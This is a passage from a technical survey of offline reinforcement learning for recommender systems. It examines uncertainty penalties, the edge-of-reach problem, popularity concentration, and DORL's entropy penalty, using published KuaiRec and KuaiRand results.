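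This is stronger evidence than a benchmark result because the customers were real and both policies came from the same simulator. It doesn't show why the constraint helped. The simulator may have been more accurate for small actions, or small actions may have produced better rankings. The norm is a rough measure of distance from the log, since two vectors of the same length can rank products very differently. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes the simulator because an action has no effect on the user's next round. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about errors that accumulate over an interaction.

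### Disagreement and predicted noise

MOPO and MOReL both need a numerical estimate of the model's uncertainty. A common way to get one is to train an ensemble, which is several copies of the model that start from different random settings. The copies should give similar predictions where the log determines the answer, but they may disagree elsewhere. Their disagreement is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data.

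Each copy can also predict how much responses vary around its prediction. This variation, called aleatoric uncertainty or noise, remains even with unlimited data. Suppose five copies predict the watch ratios of two clips.

| | Clip X | Clip Y |
|---|---|---|
| Five predictions | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 |
| Noise variance predicted by each copy | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Variance among the five predictions | 0 | 0.18 |
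| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The copies of the user model make similar predictions for clip X, which some people replay and others skip, but their predictions for clip Y differ. A penalty meant to discourage model exploitation should therefore apply mainly to clip Y.

In the DORL paper, Gao and colleagues say that they penalize both kinds of uncertainty and use the variance of an ensemble for the epistemic part. But their formula is

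P_U = maxₖ σₖ²

where σₖ² is the noise variance that copy k predicts. The copies' predicted rewards do not enter this formula, so it does not measure disagreement about the reward. It would give clip X a penalty of 0.25 and clip Y only 0.04. The maximum does rise if one copy predicts more noise than the others, but that is a disagreement about noise. MOPO's practical penalty has the same form, with the largest predicted standard deviation in place of the variance.

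Each copy learns its prediction f and its variance together by minimizing, for every logged response y,

(y − f)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

As responses accumulate, σ² settles at the average squared difference between the responses and the prediction instead of shrinking toward zero. For a click with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for p = 0.5 and 0.09 for p = 0.1 or p = 0.9. A clip that half of users click on would therefore receive a large penalty however often it appears in the log. For a rarely logged clip, the network must extrapolate σ², and the result may be high or low. Gao and colleagues assume that rarely shown items are the uncertain ones, but their formula does not guarantee this.

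Predicted noise has nevertheless worked fairly well on simulated robots. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several penalties with the model's actual errors. They first tested each model on logs from policies other than the one that produced its training data. For a harder test, they trained policies without a penalty, selected the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the true simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between penalty and error for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the cases in the same order.

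| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other logs | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The ensemble standard deviation (the square root of the total variance in the two-clip example) had the highest correlation in every column, but only by a small margin. On HalfCheetah, all three penalties were less accurate for the policies that exploited the model, which are the policies a penalty is meant to guard against.

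These results may not carry over to recommenders. The robot simulators are deterministic, so when a model predicts a lot of noise, that noise reflects the model's own errors. People's responses to a video vary for reasons the logs don't capture, so predicted noise can be high even when the average prediction is right.

### When uncertainty does not match error

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Model-Based Offline Policy Optimization with Distribution Correcting Regularization* that a model's uncertainty does not necessarily match its error. Their method, DROP, instead uses a density ratio, which measures how much more often a state-action pair occurs in simulation than in the log. If the football clip made up 30 percent of simulated choices in a state and 2 percent of logged ones, the ratio for that choice would be 15. They report results comparable to or better than earlier methods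 on standard offline benchmarks.

Distance from the log is also an imperfect measure of model error. A density ratio would penalize the second cooking clip in the example above, although the user model predicts it well. Lu and colleagues found that the successful penalties tracked model error more closely than they tracked distance from the log, and could assign high certainty to data far from the log. This supports penalizing uncertainty when the model generalizes well, but a density ratio is safer when the uncertainty estimates are poor.

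Neither approach detects an error that every copy of the model shares. Ensemble members usually have the same architecture, inputs and log. If none receives the user's recent history, none can predict boredom. In the earlier example, where the log alternates between categories A and B, every copy would overestimate satisfaction after several A clips in a row, and adding more copies would not help.

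Predicted noise could pick up part of the problem if the log also contained runs of A clips. Suppose half of the logged A clips earned 0.69 and the other half 0.47. A model without recent history as an input would predict 0.58 and a noise variance of about 0.012. But the penalty would be the same for an A clip after a long break as for the fifth A clip in a row, so it would not train the policy to vary its recommendations. Exposure bias can also produce confident agreement, for example when the log contains only fans' responses to a clip.

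CQL and BCQ learn from recorded responses, so they avoid the errors of this kind that a separate user model would introduce. If their state includes the recent history and the log contains enough repetition, they can learn that satisfaction falls. They are still subject to exposure bias because the log is their only data.

### The edge-of-reach problem

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, question whether uncertainty penalties succeed on robot benchmarks because they correct model errors. They replaced the learned model with the true simulator and changed nothing else. Since a perfect model has no uncertainty, every penalty became zero. Under the usual theory, performance should improve, but on logs from a half-trained policy, the score for the simulated robot Walker2d fell from 87.7 to 7.2, on a scale where 100 represents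 an expert. Results for HalfCheetah changed much less, and the score rose slightly on one of its three logs.

The cause is how these methods generate data. To keep errors from building up, they simulate only a few steps at a time, starting from states in the log. Suppose a recommender used five-round simulations, its state held the last five items, and no logged history contained a football clip. A state with five football clips could then occur only at the end of a simulation. The algorithm would use the estimated value of that state to train earlier choices, but it could never correct the estimate because it would never simulate a recommendation from that state. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach. The policy learns to reach those with overestimated values, and bootstrapping spreads the errors to other states.

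They confirmed this in a small artificial environment, where supplying the correct values for edge-of-reach states restored good performance, even though these were only 0.4 percent of the states sampled during training. On D4RL, the value estimates grew so large that rewards of around 100 million would have been needed to explain them, but the simulated rewards stayed below 10 and did not exceed the true ones. Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties had worked largely by accident, because model uncertainty tends to be high at edge-of-reach states.

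Their remedy, RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning), trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates as the target. The critics disagree most about states they have never been trained on, so taking the lowest estimate keeps the target conservative there. With the true simulator, RAVL scored 101.2 on the Walker2d log where the penalized method had fallen to 7.2. With a learned model and no uncertainty penalty, it roughly matched the best earlier methods.

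The edge-of-reach problem should matter less for the recommenders discussed here, because their training loop usually runs each simulated interaction until the user leaves or the interaction reaches the round limit. No rewards follow, so the algorithm does not need to estimate the value of a final state. User models are also likely to have larger errors than models of simulated robots. Sims and colleagues note that edge-of-reach effects dominate in the main robot benchmarks because the models there are highly accurate, and that other problems may involve both edge-of-reach effects and model errors. MOPO's gains on D4RL are therefore weak evidence that an uncertainty penalty corrects the errors of a user model.

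## How pessimism concentrates recommendations on popular items

An uncertainty penalty changes which items a recommender shows, whether or not it corrects the user model's errors. The log contains many responses to items that the logging policy showed often, so predictions for those items are more certain and their penalties are smaller. The recommender then shows those items more often, which adds more responses to the next log. This creates a Matthew effect, in which popular items or categories gain exposure and unpopular ones lose it.

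### From exposure to penalty

Suppose the reward is a click, the user model estimates an item's click probability by averaging past responses, and the penalty is twice the estimate's standard deviation. If users click on the item with probability p and the log contains n displays of it, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), so four times as many displays halve it.

| | Popular clip | Rarely shown clip |
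|---|---|---|
| Logged displays | 600 | 8 |
| Predicted and true reward | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Score after the penalty | 0.56 | 0.45 |

The policy shows the popular clip and earns 0.60, while the rare clip would have earned 0.75. The user model's predictions are accurate for both clips, so the policy has no error to exploit and the penalty only lowers the reward. The rare clip would have the higher penalized score if the log contained 21 displays of it, but the log contains 8, and a policy that follows the penalized scores never adds the 13 more it needs.

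Pessimism assumes that a rarely tried option with a high estimate is probably overrated. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which this assumption is correct. One option has a true reward of 1 and many trials, and the other has a true reward of 0 and a single trial with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the option with the higher average picks the worse one about 16 percent of the time, no matter how often the log contains the first option. The table adds the opposite case, in which the rarely tried option is better.

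| Better option | Errors when choosing the higher average | Errors after subtracting two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| The one with many trials | 16% | 0.1% |
| The one with a single trial | 16% | 84% |

The penalty therefore works well if the logging policy already showed the best items fairly often. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) makes this a condition of its guarantee for the lower-bound rule. The number of logged displays, N, must be at least 8C log N, where C is at least 1 divided by the probability that the logging policy chose the best option. The log needs about 7,100 displays if that probability was 1 percent, and about 1.1 million if it was 1 in 10,000.

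### Training the next model on the resulting log

Suppose the platform deploys the penalized policy, which shows the popular clip another 1,800 times, and then fits a new user model to the combined log. The popular clip now has 2,400 displays and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its score rises from 0.56 to 0.58. The rare clip still has 8 displays and a score of 0.45, and it would now need 26 displays instead of 21 to outscore the popular clip. If the platform trains only on recent data, as it might when tastes change quickly, the rare clip disappears from the log.

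A policy without a penalty can also abandon a good item. If the first eight users dislike the rare clip, its average falls below 0.60 and the policy stops showing it, so no new responses correct the estimate. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this kind of failure. In its model, customers arrive one at a time, see the results of all earlier purchases and choose between two products. Each product starts with N₀ reviews. When the products are close in quality, the probability that every customer chooses the worse one is at least on the order of 1/√N₀. This lower bound holds both when customers choose the product with the higher average and when they first subtract a margin for uncertainty.

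So pessimism is not the only approach that can get stuck on a worse option. But Banihashem and colleagues' result starts from equal numbers of reviews, while a recommender's log is very uneven. If errors are normally distributed, with the sizes used in the clip example, choosing the clip with the higher prediction would select the popular one in about 16 percent of logs, and choosing the clip with the higher penalized score would select it in about 77 percent.

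Banihashem and colleagues also show that a small share of optimistic customers, who choose by the upper bound, can greatly reduce the total loss. By buying the neglected product, they test it for everyone else. A platform could do something similar by reserving a few recommendations for items it is uncertain about.

### The penalty-weight sweep on KuaiRec

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of pessimism by training MOPO on KuaiRec with different penalty weights, λ. As λ increased, the reward per round and majority category domination (MCD) increased. Since only the weight changed, the penalty shifted recommendations toward the dominating categories in this environment.

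The sweep doesn't show that the number of displays caused the shift. The penalty in this study is a predicted noise variance, which doesn't necessarily shrink as the log grows. Videos in the dominating categories might just have had more predictable watch ratios. MCD also counts categories, not individual videos, so a video can belong to a dominating category even if it was rarely displayed. Such a video gets a low penalty only if the user model generalizes from others with the same tags, which DeepFM can do.

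MBPO uses the same training loop as MOPO but without a penalty, so comparing the two shows how large the effect was. The table includes the reported variation.

| Dataset | Method | Reward per round | MCD | Length | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec | MBPO | 0.770 ± 0.029 | 0.362 ± 0.047 | 15.6 ± 1.6 | 12.0 ± 1.3 |
| KuaiRec | MOPO | 0.892 ± 0.051 | 0.479 ± 0.062 | 12.8 ± 1.9 | 11.4 ± 1.8 |
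| KuaiRand | MBPO | 0.431 ± 0.021 | 0.306 ± 0.040 | 25.3 ± 1.8 | 10.9 ± 0.9 |
| KuaiRand | MOPO | 0.437 ± 0.019 | 0.343 ± 0.029 | 25.0 ± 1.9 | 10.9 ± 1.0 |

On KuaiRec, MOPO's interactions were 18 percent shorter than MBPO's, which outweighed its 16 percent gain in reward per round. Multiplying MCD by length gives a rough count of the videos users saw from the dominating categories. An average interaction contained about 5.7 of these videos and 10.0 from other categories under MBPO, compared with 6.1 and 6.7 under MOPO. Most of the increase in MCD therefore came from showing fewer videos from the other categories.

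The exit rule depends on repeated tags, not popularity, so this concentration does not by itself explain the shorter interactions. KuaiRec has 12 dominating categories, and a policy could rotate through five of them, using videos with one tag each, and reach the 30-round limit with an MCD of 1. A concentrated policy loses reward in this test only if it also repeats tags within a few rounds.

On KuaiRand, the two methods hardly differed, possibly because the reward there is a click, whose variance changes little between moderately popular items. The variance is 0.25 for a video that half of users click on and 0.21 for one that 30 percent click on, so a penalty based on it barely changes the ranking. Tuning may also have selected a small weight. For DORL, which uses the same uncertainty penalty, tuning selected a weight of 0.01 on KuaiRand, which would make the penalty for the most unpredictable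 click only 0.0025.

The penalty also had little effect on reward in the two older rating datasets. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (Shu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports a reward per round of 2.37 on Coat both with and without the penalty. On Yahoo, the reward was 2.18 with it and 2.15 without, a difference smaller than the variation. The paper does not provide a second test of the concentration, because it does not report MCD and its KuaiRand figures for these methods repeat those from the DORL paper.

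### Methods that learn directly from the log

Several of the model-free methods in the same comparison have a high MCD, which seems at first to support the link between pessimism and popularity. One is Critic Regularized Regression (CRR), which steers the policy away from choices outside the log.

| Method | KuaiRec MCD | KuaiRec length | KuaiRand MCD | KuaiRand length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 0.667 ± 0.000 | 3.0 | 0.998 ± 0.024 | 2.0 |
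| CRR | 0.865 ± 0.017 | 4.7 | 0.733 ± 0.019 | 6.6 |
| CQL | 0.386 ± 0.385 | 3.2 | 0.778 ± 0.000 | 9.0 |
| SQN | 0.686 ± 0.093 | 5.1 | 0.621 ± 0.187 | 4.6 |

Gao and colleagues cite BCQ's high MCD and short interactions as evidence of a severe Matthew effect, but the interactions are so short that a few videos determine the MCD. BCQ's MCD of 0.998 on KuaiRand means that both videos in a two-round interaction almost always came from dominating categories. Since those categories contain 80 percent of the training items, two videos drawn at random would both come from them 64 percent of the time. BCQ's almost constant interaction length suggests that it showed nearly every user the same pair of videos, in which case the 0.998 reflects only that pair. Its MCD of 0.667 on KuaiRec corresponds to two videos out of three.

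CQL is also pessimistic, but its average MCD on KuaiRec was only 0.386, close to that of unpenalized MBPO. The variation was nearly as large as the average (0.385), so the policy's concentration must have changed widely during training. Yu and colleagues, who developed the EasyRL4Rec library, later ran CQL on KuaiRec with different settings and obtained about twice the cumulative reward (5.28, up from 2.51), with interactions lasting 5.1 rounds. They did not measure its MCD, but the difference in reward is another reason not to rely on a single figure for CQL.

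### Items that the log never contains

Work on new items, which have no logged responses, provides independent evidence. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) require a new policy to earn at least 95 percent of the logging policy's reward with high probability. They check this with a lower bound calculated from logged responses, each weighted by how much more often the new policy would choose that item than the logging policy did. An item that the logging policy never chose adds nothing to the bound, so if a policy gives a tenth of its recommendations to new items, that tenth effectively counts as zero reward.

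The first test of the method was a simulation based on film ratings, with 800 films that the logging policy could recommend and 200 new ones that it could not. The constrained policy always met the reward requirement but hardly ever chose a new film, even when the logging policy did worse than random selection.

In a second experiment, each method chose labels for documents. The logging policy could use 8,000 of the labels and the other 2,000 were new, so random selection would choose a new label 20 percent of the time. The table shows how often each method chose one.

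| Method | Poor logging policy | Medium | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 16.7% | 12.3% | 13.1% |
| Conservative estimates (CQL) | 28.4% | 25.4% | 30.1% |
| Safety constraint, one deployment | 9.1% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Safety constraint, five deployments | 10.8% | 6.7% | 2.4% |

The constraint reduced the use of new labels most when the logging policy was good, because there was less room for improvement to offset the zeros. Without the constraint, the policies earned 56 to 84 percent of the logging policy's reward, while the constrained policy earned 104 to 110 percent in its first deployment. Over several deployments, Kiyohara and colleagues relaxed the constraint whenever earlier policies had exceeded the requirement. This increased the use of new labels, but with a near-optimal logging policy, 2 of 30 runs missed the requirement.

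The CQL version chose new labels more often than both the version with no safety constraint and random selection. New items violate the coverage assumption behind CQL's guarantee, so whether a pessimistic method avoids unlogged items depends on how it estimates their value. The experiments involved single choices with partly artificial rewards, so they do not show how strongly a constraint would concentrate recommendations over a whole interaction.

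### Concentration without an uncertainty penalty

Two methods in the DORL comparison do not guard against overestimation. The ε-greedy method shows the item with the highest DeepFM prediction, apart from occasional random choices, and UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty instead of a penalty. Their MCD was 0.823 and 0.811 on KuaiRec, and 0.773 and 0.789 on KuaiRand. These values are close to the training mix's 0.8 and far above MOPO's. Gao and colleagues explain that neither method plans for long-term reward, so both tend to repeat the same items.

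Ordinary recommendation models can concentrate exposure on popular items more than their training data does. In a dataset from the review site Douban, the most popular 20 percent of items had 86.3 percent of the interactions. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* that a matrix factorization model trained on this data gave those items more than 99.7 percent of recommendation slots.

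Lin and colleagues trace the amplification to the table of predicted scores for all users and items. This table is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, and the strongest almost exactly matched item popularity (cosine similarity above 0.98). Short embeddings leave less room for the weaker patterns, which represent more specific tastes. Training also learns the strongest pattern first, so stopping early favors popular items. Their explanation may apply only partly to the greedy methods here, because they studied models that predict which items a user will interact with, while the KuaiRec user model predicts how much of a video a user will watch.

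*FairDiff* (2026) reports a related pattern in sequential recommenders, which became more accurate on popular items during training and less accurate on unpopular ones. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning can narrow recommendations when the reward is a raw predicted score. The causes are less well understood for reinforcement learning than for supervised training. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (2026) studies popularity bias in generative recommenders but leaves the mechanism under reinforcement learning to future work.

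A policy can also concentrate on a few items without favoring popular ones. Yu and colleagues trained three standard policy-learning algorithms on KuaiRec against a user model with no penalty, and measured coverage of just 0.15 to 0.20 percent. If this is a share of the 3,327 test videos, it amounts to five to seven videos. One of the algorithms still scored relatively high on novelty, a measure of how unpopular the recommended items are. Yu and colleagues' library has a test mode that permits repeats, so a policy could rotate through five videos with different tags without triggering an exit rule that checks the last four. MCD would not reveal this kind of concentration, because five videos can come from five uncommon categories.

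Negative sampling, which treats items without a response as disliked, can make a user model pessimistic even without an added penalty. Yu and colleagues trained user models on MovieLens with different numbers of negative samples. The model with none predicted ratings most accurately, but the policy trained against it received much less reward than the model predicted. They suggest adding negative samples to reduce this overestimation, although doing so could strengthen the popularity bias that Li and colleagues criticized.

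### How much of the concentration pessimism explains

MBPO, MOPO and the greedy methods all use DeepFM, so comparing them roughly measures the effect of pessimism. On KuaiRec, MCD is about 45 percentage points lower with MBPO than with the greedy methods, and adding MOPO's penalty raises it by 12 points. On KuaiRand, MCD is about 48 points lower with MBPO, and the penalty raises it by about 4 points, which is about the size of the reported variation.

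MBPO's values are close to what a policy would score if it chose every category equally often. If each video had one tag, that score would be 12/31 (0.39) on KuaiRec and 13/46 (0.28) on KuaiRand. Training over whole interactions thus removed most of the preference for dominating categories, probably because varied recommendations keep the simulated user from leaving. Pessimism restored about a quarter of that preference on KuaiRec and less than a tenth on KuaiRand.

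Some of the restored preference for popular videos may be justified, if the unpenalized policy was choosing uncommon videos because the user model overrated them. The penalty does harm when it removes uncommon videos that users would have liked. Measuring this harm would require comparing the true rewards of the videos that MOPO dropped with those of the videos it showed instead, which is possible because KuaiRec's test matrix is nearly complete.

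## DORL: penalizing states where the logs show little variety

Gao and colleagues designed DORL (debiased model-based offline reinforcement learning) to keep MOPO's protection against errors without concentrating recommendations on popular categories. DORL keeps MOPO's uncertainty penalty and adds an entropy penalty, which lowers the reward in states where the logging policy tended to show the same few items next. The learned policy therefore gets more reward by steering interactions toward states where the logging policy showed many different items next. Gao and colleagues call this counterfactual exploration because the policy explores only within the log, without trying anything on real users.

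### Splitting the error in one round

The argument for DORL starts from the one-step mismatch G(s, a), the error from simulating one round and leaving the rest to real users. Gao and colleagues split it into two parts:

|G(s, a)| ≤ d₁ + γd_V

Here d₁ is the error in the immediate reward, |E[r̂] − E[r]|. The term d_V is the error in the value of the next state, |E[V(ŝ′)] − E[V(s′)]|, where V is the real return the policy would earn from a given state onward.

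In the earlier football clip example, d₁ is 0.9 and d_V is 1.0. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 1.8, which equals the mismatch. If the policy instead earned 1.0 from the false state and 2.0 from the real one, the errors would cancel and the mismatch would be zero, but the bound would still be 1.8.

Gao and colleagues consider d₁ straightforward to estimate and d_V hard. They argue that MOPO makes d_V large because its pessimism strengthens the Matthew effect, which reduces long-term satisfaction. This doesn't follow from the definition, because d_V is large only if the predicted and real responses lead to next states of different value. Suppose the policy recommends yet another dance clip and the user leaves out of boredom, regardless of how much of it she watches. Both next states then have zero value, so d_V is zero, even though the policy has lost all later reward.

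### From uniform exposure to entropy

Gao and colleagues next consider a logging policy that chooses every item equally often. They argue that a user model trained on enough data from such a policy could learn unbiased preferences, and that both d₁ and d_V could fall to zero. They therefore penalize states in which the real logging policy, β, was far from uniform.

Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a catalogue of |A| items, uniform choice gives each item a probability of 1/|A|, and the divergence is

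D(s) = Σ β(a | s) log[β(a | s) / (1/|A|)] = log |A| − H(s)

where H(s) = −Σ β(a | s) log β(a | s) is the entropy of the logging policy in state s. Entropy is highest when the logging policy spread its choices evenly. Since log |A| is the same in every state, a lower entropy always means a higher divergence. The order of the two distributions matters here. With the uniform policy first, the divergence would be infinite in any state where the logging policy never showed one of the items.

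The table gives the values for a catalogue of four items. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, log 4, gives a normalized entropy between 0 and 1.

| Share of each item in the logged choices | Entropy | Normalized entropy | Divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 1.28 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 | 0.12 | 1.22 |

DORL's training reward is the prediction minus both weighted penalties:

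r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ₁P_U(s, a) − λ₂D(s)

P_U is the same uncertainty penalty as in Gao and colleagues' version of MOPO, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the sizes of the two penalties. The signs in the paper are inconsistent. Gao and colleagues define P_E as −D(s) and write the total penalty as P_U + P_E. Subtracting that total, as MOPO does, would raise the reward in states with little variety. Their final reward formula instead adds λ₂P_E, which lowers the reward in those states, as they intended.

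### Estimating variety from the log

To calculate the entropy, DORL needs a record of what the logging policy did in each state. The policy's own states are lists of numbers that rarely repeat exactly, so Gao and colleagues define the state for this purpose as the last k recommended items, ignoring their order.

Suppose the latest three videos in a simulated interaction are 7, 3 and 8. For k = 3, DORL searches all users' logs for places where these three videos appeared consecutively, in any order. It counts how often each video came next and calculates the entropy of those frequencies. It then does the same for k = 2, using videos 3 and 8, and for k = 1, using only video 8. Finally, it adds the three entropies and scales the sum to between 0 and 1.

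Ignoring the order of three videos produces up to six times as many matches, but long patterns are still rare. The 10,728 videos in KuaiRec's training log can form about 206 billion sets of three, and with only 12.5 million interactions, the log can contain at most about one in 16,000 of those sets. Single videos (k = 1) have much more data, with an average of nearly 1,200 interactions each.

A rare pattern produces a low entropy even if the logging policy varied its choices. If a pattern occurs once, only one video follows it and the entropy is zero, just as it is when the same video follows a pattern thousands of times. If a pattern occurs ten times and ten different videos follow it, its entropy is log 10, or about 0.25 after division by log 10,728. If a pattern occurs 10,000 times and 50 videos follow it equally often, its normalized entropy is about 0.42. A pattern that never occurs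 has no frequencies, and Gao and colleagues do not specify what value DORL uses for it.

The entropy penalty therefore partly measures how often the log contains a sequence. Popular videos appear in more sequences, so the penalty could steer the policy back toward them, which is the opposite of its purpose. Correcting for the estimated entropy that each sequence loses to its small sample would reduce this problem, though not for sequences that occur only once or twice.

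### How a penalty on the state changes the recommendation

D(s) depends on the state, not on the item the policy is about to recommend, so it lowers the reward of every item in that state by the same amount. It therefore cannot change which item has the highest immediate reward. In an actor-critic algorithm, it also cancels out of the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), because both terms contain it.

The penalty works through the states that follow. Suppose a policy can show a dance clip with a predicted reward of 0.80 or a cooking clip with a predicted reward of 0.75. Either way, one more round follows, with a predicted reward of 1.0. After the dance clip, the logging policy showed four items with frequencies of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent. After the cooking clip, it showed them equally often. If λ₂ = 0.1 and the penalty uses one minus the normalized entropy, the penalty in the next state is 0.088 after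 the dance clip and zero after the cooking clip. With γ = 0.9, the returns are

dance: 0.80 + 0.9 × (1.0 − 0.088) = 1.62

cooking: 0.75 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.65

Without the penalty, the dance clip would have scored higher, 1.70 to 1.65. A recommender that maximized only the next reward would still choose it, and so would DORL in the last round, when no later state matters.

Gao and colleagues' equations use the state before the recommendation, as in this example, but in their illustration of the log search, the pattern already includes the video being recommended, so the penalty would affect that choice immediately. Their state tracker also uses the penalized rewards, scaled to between 0 and 1, so the penalties change the states on which the policy trains.

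### The effect of the constant when users can leave

Replacing the divergence with the entropy changes the reward by the same constant in every round. If every interaction lasts 30 rounds, this adds the same total to every policy's reward and doesn't affect how the policies rank. The ranking can change when simulated users can leave early, because the total then depends on how long they stay.

Suppose, leaving aside the uncertainty penalty and the discount, that the predicted reward is 0.8, the normalized entropy is 0.6 and λ₂ = 5. Subtracting λ₂ times the normalized divergence (1 − 0.6 = 0.4) gives a reward of 0.8 − 5 × 0.4 = −1.2 per round. Adding λ₂ times the normalized entropy instead gives 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = 3.8 per round.

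| Training reward | Per round | Total over 5 rounds | Total over 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the divergence | −1.2 | −6 | −36 |
| Add the entropy | 3.8 | 19 | 114 |

The divergence term rewards the policy for making the user leave as soon as possible, whereas the entropy term rewards it for keeping the user for all 30 rounds. The entropy term does this even if every state has the same entropy, in which case the log gives no reason to prefer one state over another.

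Gao and colleagues scale the entropy to between 0 and 1 and add it to the reward, as in the lower row of the table. They set λ₂ to 5 for KuaiRec, so a round could earn a bonus several times larger than the average watch ratio of about 0.8. Some of DORL's effect may therefore come from rewarding long interactions rather than from variety in the log. Their comparison does not include a policy trained with an equally large constant bonus and no entropy calculation, which would measure this.

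### Results on KuaiRec and KuaiRand

The table adds DORL to the results for MBPO and MOPO, which Gao and colleagues obtained with the same user model and exit rule.

| Dataset | Method | Cumulative reward | Reward per round | Length | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec | MBPO | 12.0 ± 1.3 | 0.770 | 15.6 | 0.362 |
| KuaiRec | MOPO | 11.4 ± 1.8 | 0.892 | 12.8 | 0.479 |
| KuaiRec | DORL | 20.5 ± 2.7 | 0.767 | 26.7 | 0.379 |
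| KuaiRand | MBPO | 10.9 ± 0.9 | 0.431 | 25.3 | 0.306 |
| KuaiRand | MOPO | 10.9 ± 1.0 | 0.437 | 25.0 | 0.343 |
| KuaiRand | DORL | 11.9 ± 1.0 | 0.428 | 27.6 | 0.296 |

On KuaiRec, DORL earned 79 percent more total reward than MOPO. Its interactions were slightly more than twice as long, but it earned 14 percent less per round. Gao and colleagues accept the lower reward per round in exchange for exploration. DORL's reward per round was almost the same as MBPO's, so it did not keep MOPO's advantage in choosing videos that people watch for longer.

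DORL's MCD was well below MOPO's but slightly above MBPO's. Its interactions were still 71 percent longer than MBPO's, so a lower share of dominating categories cannot explain that difference. The propensity-weighted policy had a much lower MCD (0.215), but its interactions lasted only 16.7 rounds. DORL's advantage on KuaiRec must have come from spacing out videos with the same tags, whether or not those tags were popular.

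On KuaiRand, DORL earned 8 percent more than MOPO, a difference slightly smaller than the reported variation. MBPO and MOPO already lasted 25 of the 30 permitted rounds, which left little room for improvement. The selected entropy weight was also only 0.05, a hundredth of the weight on KuaiRec, so the entropy term could change the reward by at most 0.05 per round.

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with many combinations of λ₁ and the entropy weight λ₂, then averaged the results over λ₁ to isolate the effect of λ₂. As λ₂ increased, interactions became longer and MCD fell on both datasets. This is better evidence that the entropy term has an effect than the comparison with MOPO, for which they tuned each method separately.

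The sweep is a limited guide to DORL's main results. It plots weights from 0 to 1, but the KuaiRec result used a weight of 5. The averages also include policies with very large uncertainty penalties (candidate values of λ₁ went up to 100), so part of the fall in MCD could come from the entropy term offsetting pessimism that no one would choose in practice. The plots show length and MCD but not reward, so readers cannot tell how much reward per round the policy gave up at each weight.

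### A later comparison with plain actor-critic training

Yu and colleagues, whose EasyRL4Rec team included some of DORL's developers, reran DORL alongside A2C (advantage actor-critic), the algorithm on which it is based. A2C trained against a user model with neither penalty. They trained both for 100 passes with one random seed and averaged the results over the last quarter of training.

| Dataset | Method | Cumulative reward | Reward per round | Length |
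|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec | A2C | 25.2 | 0.84 | 29.9 |
| KuaiRec | DORL | 22.5 | 0.75 | 29.9 |
| Coat | A2C | 81.8 | 2.73 | 29.9 |
| Coat | DORL | 77.0 | 2.60 | 29.6 |
| MovieLens | A2C | 32.4 | 3.25 | 10.0 |
| MovieLens | DORL | 45.8 | 2.64 | 17.3 |

On KuaiRec and Coat, A2C's interactions reached the round limit without any penalty, so DORL's could not last longer. DORL also earned less per round, so its total reward was lower. On MovieLens, A2C's interactions lasted only ten rounds. DORL earned 19 percent less per round there, but its interactions lasted 74 percent longer, so its total was 41 percent higher.

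The KuaiRec result conflicts with the original study, in which policies from the plain training loop lasted an average of 15.6 rounds. The original averages include the early passes, when policies are still learning to avoid the exit, so part of DORL's gain may come from learning this sooner. The two studies also used different settings. Neither comparison with the unpenalized method isolates the entropy term, because DORL also has an uncertainty penalty.

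On KuaiRec, Yu and colleagues measured a novelty score of 3.12 for DORL and 2.39 for A2C, so DORL recommended less popular videos. But it covered almost the same share of the test videos as A2C, 0.21 percent, which would be about seven videos. A policy can evidently satisfy the entropy term by moving through a small set of videos that the logging policy followed with many different videos.

The same comparison included a method that gives the policy an extra reward for exploring, to increase coverage and diversity directly. On KuaiRec, its coverage was 2.74 percent, or about 91 videos, and its cumulative reward was 20.9, 7 percent below DORL's. On MovieLens, its cumulative reward was only 25.9. Rewarding the policy's own variety thus led to a much wider range of recommendations than rewarding variety in the log, but lowered cumulative reward by an amount that depended on the dataset.

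### Whether the bound justifies the entropy penalty

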